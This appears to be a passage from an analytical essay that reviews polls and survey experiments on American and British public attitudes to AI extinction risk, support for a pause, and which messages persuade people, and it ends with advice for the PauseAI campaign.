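Support for a pause depends heavily on the other options in the poll. When Politico offered two positions, 48 per cent agreed that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent preferred to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. Many of those 47 per cent would presumably have picked the pause in Politico's poll, because it was closer to their view.

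Quinnipiac's 30 per cent is probably the better guide to how many Americans support something like PauseAI's demand, because respondents could have chosen a milder option. It is also consistent with CBS News's finding that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. The figure is some comfort to PauseAI, since 30 per cent of American adults is about 80 million people. But politicians will notice that slowing down is more popular and much easier to promise.

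There is also no clear sign that support for a pause has grown in the three and a half years since the open letter of March 2023, even though AI has become much more capable. Soon after the letter, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 per cent of Americans would support the pause and 25 per cent would oppose it. YouGov's versions of the question found 58 to 61 per cent in support. Politico's 48 per cent isn't comparable with either, but it is not an overwhelming majority.

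People support regulation more readily than a pause. Eighty-six per cent told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9 per cent disagreed. That question is better than most because it includes a drawback. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and that majorities in both parties prefer mandatory safety standards to deregulation. An off switch is a good idea if anyone can build one that works, but voters give up nothing by supporting it, so such broad support is unsurprising.

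Bans poll well when the technology doesn't exist yet. The Future of Life Institute commissioned Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. The institute reported that 64 per cent thought developers should not create superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never create it. That figure combines support for a conditional ban with support for a permanent one, much as the institute's own statement did that month. Both Stop AI and PauseAI could cite the result as support, but it doesn't show how many people agree with Stop AI that nobody should ever build such a system.

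None of these questions mentions a treaty, which is what PauseAI wants. Someone who would like American companies to stop might change their mind if Chinese companies carried on, and someone who opposes the United States stopping alone might accept an agreement that both countries could check. AP-NORC's results suggest that what China does matters to respondents, especially Republicans, who are more likely than Democrats to think competing with China is highly important. A better question would let people choose between an inspected pause in both countries, a pause in the United States alone, no pause, and "don't know".

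Pollsters have asked more about the people who run AI companies than about the people who protest against them. In a Quinnipiac poll, only 24 per cent of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders. Even so, about half of the people in Politico's poll thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe their own warnings, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. It's reasonable to believe people you don't trust when they say something that could hurt their own business. Protesters don't have that advantage, and people who agree with them about AI may still dislike them. When Just Stop Oil was blocking roads in Britain, most people there were worried about climate change, but most also had an unfavourable view of the group.

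## Experiments on how people understand existential risk

Polls can show how many people fear AI, but not what made them afraid or what might change their minds. Survey experiments can test possible causes by randomly giving people different texts or questions. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from what they read. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, and only about one in eight used this method. Hardly any of the 251 dealt with artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Good experiments on extinction risk are rarer still, and many are small.

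### Extinction and present harms

Critics of the AI safety movement often say warnings about extinction take attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If this distraction hypothesis is right, PauseAI may be hurting the causes of the people it marches with.

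*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and all were American except for 1,500 British people in the second experiment. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have started with similar opinions.

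People who had just read about extinction mostly did not rate present harms as less serious than the control group did, which suggests that extinction doesn't distract people from those harms. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their rating for present harms by 0.18 points. The third experiment, the largest, found increases of 0.25 and 0.12, although the second of these could be due to chance. Participants in that experiment thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

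One result supports the critics, but it did not repeat. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms, if they happened, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was of borderline statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, small enough to be chance. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of those would look significant by chance at the usual threshold, so the failure to repeat should carry more weight than the original finding.

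A Clearer Thinking survey of 16 worries about AI also gives the critics little support. People who were more worried about one thing tended to be more worried about the rest, and a single general level of concern accounted for about half the variation in their answers. If worries competed for people's attention, one would expect something closer to the opposite.

But participants in these studies could give every harm the top score, whereas newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time and must choose which harms to address. Many critics are complaining about journalists and politicians, whom the experiments didn't test. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The finding still matters for a joint march, because a speech about extinction is unlikely to make the crowd care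 less about stolen artwork.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, including that models trained on human writing might be unusually good at understanding human values. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. Audience members answered the same anonymous poll before and after the event, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed it both times. Soares wrote the paper with Kestin, so he was helping to assess his own talk.

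| Answers of the same 89 people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| "Very" or "completely" confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |
| Strongly agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 73% | 85% |

Most people's estimates stayed the same. Twenty-nine rose and six fell, and those who knew least about the subject changed the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Only seven of the 32 who had heard a great deal raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The people who had heard only a little hadn't started from lower estimates, so they weren't just catching up. They also gained the most confidence, which is slightly worrying because they had listened to only one speaker for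 an hour.

Ten experts are too few to show much, but a larger survey of AI experts is consistent with their answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that experts became slightly more concerned after reading articles about AI safety, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

The Harvard audience's reaction to the talk doesn't show how other people would react. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and 93 per cent of them already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, compared with only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates asked about the same statement in 2024. About 180 people attended, and half of them are missing from the results. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if they were the ones Soares had failed to convince, the true shift was smaller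 than the measured one.

There was also no control group. Some people may have changed their answers because they had just heard a speaker argue for a high number and felt they ought to give one, or because they were answering for a second time. To find out, the organisers could have invited twice as many people and sent a random half to a talk about something else.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test by AI Impacts. The group gave each American participant one of eleven arguments that AI might threaten humanity, and asked for their estimate of the risk before and after. One of the eleven was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found the dummy the third most compelling, and two of the real arguments were worse than it at raising estimates.

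### Which messages persuade

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about threats to humanity, ran the first tests of news coverage. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes one from December 2022, in which 500 Americans and Dutch people each saw one of ten articles or videos. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos raised it more than articles did. Again there was no control group. The researchers also counted people who added AI to their list of possible causes of extinction, or moved it up the list, but these people had just seen an item on that subject and may have been remembering it as much as being persuaded by it.

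A second test in April 2023 used seven items, with 50 Americans seeing each. An essay in *Time* by Yudkowsky, who wanted AI development shut down, raised the average estimate by 11 points, while a milder *Time* essay raised it by about 4. Measured by people's lists, an *Economist* article increased awareness in 52 per cent of its readers, compared with around 30 per cent for two Fox News items. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trust explains this, since more than 80 per cent of participants trusted *The Economist* at least somewhat and fewer than 60 per cent trusted Fox. But the items also differed in content, and one Fox item was a video of the White House responding to concerns about AI. With 50 people per item, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 20 points, so the observed gap of about 22 points is weak evidence.

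The effect of the messenger is just as hard to separate from that of the message. A CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings did especially well in the first test, and one reader of Otto's summary credited Hawking's reputation. Another reader pointed out that most of the video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary maker, and that an article mainly about Hawking had not done especially well.

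In the main round of its test, AI Impacts found that 20 per cent of people raised their estimate of the risk after reading an argument, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest left it unchanged. The average rose by 1.3 points. The most persuasive arguments were about human affairs getting out of control, for instance because people build catastrophic tools or because everything happens too fast. Arguments about AI as a new species or a rival with its own goals came next. With about 45 people per argument, the ranking is only suggestive, and AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy".

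The argument that experts are worried, which campaigners use most, performed worst. This may have been because it gave the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction, for example 5 per cent, while participants' own estimates averaged 24 per cent. A reader suggested that participants lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure. If so, quoting the typical AI researcher's estimate could reassure people, and the 10 per cent that protesters shouted in September 2026 might reassure some of them too.

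Counterarguments had a larger effect than any of this. In an early round of 40 people, AI Impacts listed objections beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When it removed the objections, estimates went up on average. The sample was small, but voters hear objections, so experiments that leave them out probably overstate how persuasive the message is. The Harvard audience also heard objections and still became more worried, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them.

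Newer tests suggest that an article's style matters less than its subject. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans articles that described AI either as something that thinks and decides or in more mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to most of their opinions. Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. It was unclear whether the packet made them more worried about humans losing control of AI. The researchers had to compare these 97 people's answers with their own earlier ones, and the questions before and after were different for several topics, including safety testing and loss of control. The researchers also excluded anyone who did badly on a reading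 test, so the results apply to careful readers.

The largest recent comparison of message topics found existential risk the least compelling overall. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked highest among 18 to 24-year-olds, who placed it fourth of the six topics.

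This method only ranks messages, so it can't show whether the extinction messages would have persuaded anyone by themselves. Nobody signed a petition, either. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a subject, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The test took place almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation, and the extinction messages might do better now that people have heard insiders talk about extinction.

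None of these researchers retested their participants weeks later, so nobody knows how long the effects last. Otto cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect tends to persist, in which case the rise of 6.8 points in the first test would shrink to 3.4. Coverage that continues for months might do more than one article. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports how many Americans named AI when asked, without any mention of AI, to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century.

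| Survey | Named AI among the three |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026, after that summer's hacking incidents | 34% |

If each of the last two surveys had about 300 participants, as the latest one did, a ten-point rise is more than chance would normally produce. The rise is compatible with polls in which general opinion of AI barely moved, because AI can become the first thing people think of when someone mentions extinction even if they like it no less than before. The group calls the method rough and doesn't put much weight on the 34 per cent. The survey participants come from Prolific, whose users are more educated and left-leaning than Americans in general and spend a lot of time online. In Britain, Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) put a similar question to about 1,500 people,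 also through Prolific, in the summer of 2024. The report estimated that 9 per cent of British adults would have named AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear and similar weapons.

### What people picture

Someone who lists "AI" as a possible cause of extinction may be imagining a robot army, a dictator with better surveillance or a computer that launches missiles by mistake. The Existential Risk Observatory counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, so its figures include all of these.

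Films provide many of the images. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews with experts, who complained that popular stories about AI owe more to science fiction writers than to the technology. One saw many of these stories as versions of Pinocchio, such as that of Commander Data in *Star Trek*, a machine that wants to be a person. The interviews show only what experts think the public has absorbed. Trippenbach and colleagues think films help people imagine losing control of AI but also make the danger seem to belong with superheroes and villains.

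When researchers ask about specific worries, people mostly choose things other people might do with AI. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked well above the other 13 worries in Clearer Thinking's survey. This fits Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans fear people misusing AI than AI acting alone. It may also explain why AI Impacts had the most success with arguments about human affairs getting out of control.

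Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on focus groups, where participants tended to describe AI as part of an economy that was already unfair to them. A participant from Illinois said of rich people and "tech bros", "They just see dollar signs." People worried about losing their jobs, losing respect and being easy to replace. Participants in one group of worried, politically active AI users saw AI as part of a wider loss of control. Campaigners also use "loss of control" to describe a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. A person who tells a pollster that humans are losing control of AI could mean either. If they mean that billionaires are in charge, a well-run AI company with obedient models would not reassure them.

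### Numbers that depend on the answer box

Several of these studies rely on people's estimates of the chance of extinction, which can change enormously depending on how researchers ask. The Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 2 per cent. In a follow-up, the institute first showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million.

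The first answer is 600,000 times the second. In a world of 8 billion people, that is the difference between 160 million expected deaths and about 270. A government should treat AI as an emergency if it believes the first number, but could reasonably be more concerned about lightning if it believes the second.

Most people have no number in mind until someone asks for one. A person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely will pick a small number, usually 1 or 2 on a percentage scale. After reading about lightning, the same person will think of a small number as one in several million. The lower answer isn't necessarily more accurate, because the examples may have pulled people's estimates too low. Experts who have thought about their estimates for years are probably less easily swayed, but the institute hadn't tested that.

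Smaller changes, such as the answer format, also affect estimates. AI Impacts got lower estimates when people chose from ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider, possibly because buttons marked "under 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low answers seem acceptable.

Average estimates can also misrepresent what most people believe. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* estimated that the median American would put the chance of extinction at about 15 per cent, but that the most common answer would be about 1 per cent and that 13 per cent of people would say exactly zero. If nine people say 1 per cent and a tenth says 90, the average is almost 10 per cent, which none of them believes. Similarly, a few people who raise their estimates sharply can produce a large rise in the average. This may have happened with some of the Existential Risk Observatory's items, including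 a CNN video whose viewers' average estimate rose by 9 points while the median moved much less.

The experiments are still useful. If researchers ask two random groups the same question in the same way, a difference between their answers shows that the message had an effect. But the numbers can't support a claim such as "the public thinks there is a 15 per cent chance of extinction".

### Believing it and carrying on

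Many people who say AI will probably destroy humanity also use it. In October 2025, 53 per cent of American adults told YouGov that this outcome was likely, and Quinnipiac's surveys around that time found that at least 67 per cent had used AI tools. If both figures are about right, at least 20 per cent of adults must have used AI tools and also say that AI is likely to destroy humanity.

People who fear AI can use it without being hypocrites. One person who gives up ChatGPT makes no difference to whether anyone builds a superintelligence, just as one person who gives up flying hardly affects the climate. People who share the fear can even work in AI, as Evan Hubinger does on alignment at Anthropic. Using AI is therefore a poor test of whether someone believes in the danger. Voting, writing to a politician and joining a group are better tests, and Jain's poll found that expecting extinction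 made very little difference to whether voters treated AI as a leading issue.

One possible explanation is that many people don't mean what they tell pollsters. Somebody who really expected AI to kill their children would presumably think about it often. But in *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2024), 60 per cent of 4,890 American adults said they worried about AI in their daily lives only a little or not at all, and 3 per cent said they worried nearly all the time. People can believe something without dwelling on it, as most do with their own death, but this result and the lightning example together suggest that many people hold their answers about extinction only loosely.

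Psychologists who study risk have other explanations, and the one with the most experimental support is distance, the idea that people neglect dangers that seem remote from their own lives. In Clearer Thinking's survey, 55 per cent of people were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4 per cent were more worried for themselves than for society. People who fear extinction should be about as worried for themselves as for society, because it would kill them too.

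Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tried to make policy problems feel closer by having people write a story, with an AI's help, about one disrupting their own lives. They ran two randomised experiments, one with 1,007 people on cuts to science funding and one with 894 on cyberattacks against satellites. In both, the problem felt closer to people who wrote about it than to people who read an expert's story on the same subject. Support for action rose by about half a standard deviation for satellites, which is a lot, but by less than a third of that for science funding. Support for science funding also wasn't clearly higher than among people who wrote about something unrelated. The effects were generally larger for people who knew little about the issue, as at Harvard.

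Climate research gives reason for similar caution. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomised test in which letters that appeared to come from people living with climate change in the future stirred readers' emotions but did not make them more willing to act. A letter from the reader's own future child did little better than one from a stranger. People do feel distant from such dangers, and a good story can reduce that distance, but those who feel close to a danger don't always act on it.

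Dread explains why people fear extinction by AI better than it explains why they don't act. The psychologist Paul Slovic found in the 1980s that people are most alarmed by hazards that seem catastrophic and uncontrollable, and want the government to regulate those strictly. Extinction by AI fits that description, and polls find wide support for strict rules. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that dread can also backfire, because people reminded of death defend themselves by dismissing the message. They admit that nobody has tested this for AI. The evidence for the theory they rely on has also weakened. When 21 laboratories in the Many Labs 4 project tried to reproduce one of its classic results, they found no effect.

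Helplessness is a more promising explanation. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues combined the results of studies that had tested frightening messages on about 27,000 people in total. The messages generally worked, and worked better if they also told people what they could do. This is some evidence against the claim by Matthew Hall of Stop AI that frightened people shut down. But most of the studies were about health, where people can often reduce the risk themselves, for example by quitting smoking. Voters don't have that kind of control over AI companies. The direct evidence that helplessness matters for AI is mostly remarks like that of the truck driver who told the Associated Press he had no way to control it.

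Distrust of experts probably matters less. In Trippenbach and colleagues' survey of five countries, 42 per cent of people thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did. However, people who distrust the companies have a reason to want them restrained. The failure of AI Impacts' argument from expert opinion looks like better evidence that distrust matters, but the 5 per cent figure may explain that failure. People can also believe an expert completely and still leave the problem to other experts.

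### What this means for a campaign built on fear

Frightening people more is unlikely to be the best use of a campaign's time. A single article or talk typically raised the average estimate of extinction risk by a few percentage points, and millions of people already say the risk is serious without doing anything about it. A frightening message will probably lead more people to act if it also asks for something specific that an ordinary person can do, such as attending a meeting or asking an MP to support a particular amendment. PauseAI already has many such requests, but nobody has published a test of whether adding one to a warning about extinction has this effect.

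Talking about jobs or children first might bring in more people, but each has a drawback. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and thought retraining was their own responsibility. Worry about children is easier to turn into a demand for a law, and both American parties share it. That law might require independent testing of all powerful models, which would also help against larger dangers, but it might only add parental controls to chatbots.

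Transformer suggests that everyday worries about AI may lead people to worry about existential risk. The experiments haven't tested this, and nobody has shown that reading about job losses makes people more concerned about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi showed that reading about extinction doesn't generally make people care less about present harms. The correlation in Clearer Thinking's survey is encouraging, but it could simply mean that some people worry about everything.

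Campaigners' messages will probably also work less well outside an experiment. Newcomers are the easiest to persuade, but they have usually heard the fewest objections, and a week later they may see a rival's advertisement or hear a president call the danger a hoax. A reader of the AI Impacts study suggested printing an answer after each objection, which would be easy to try. Campaigners could likewise raise and answer the main objections themselves while they still have the person's attention.

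PauseAI could use Activoice, its tool for emailing politicians, to measure actions instead of opinions. It could randomly show each visitor a page about extinction, jobs or both, and count how many people send an email from each page. Three months later it could ask the same people to write again and see which group still responds.
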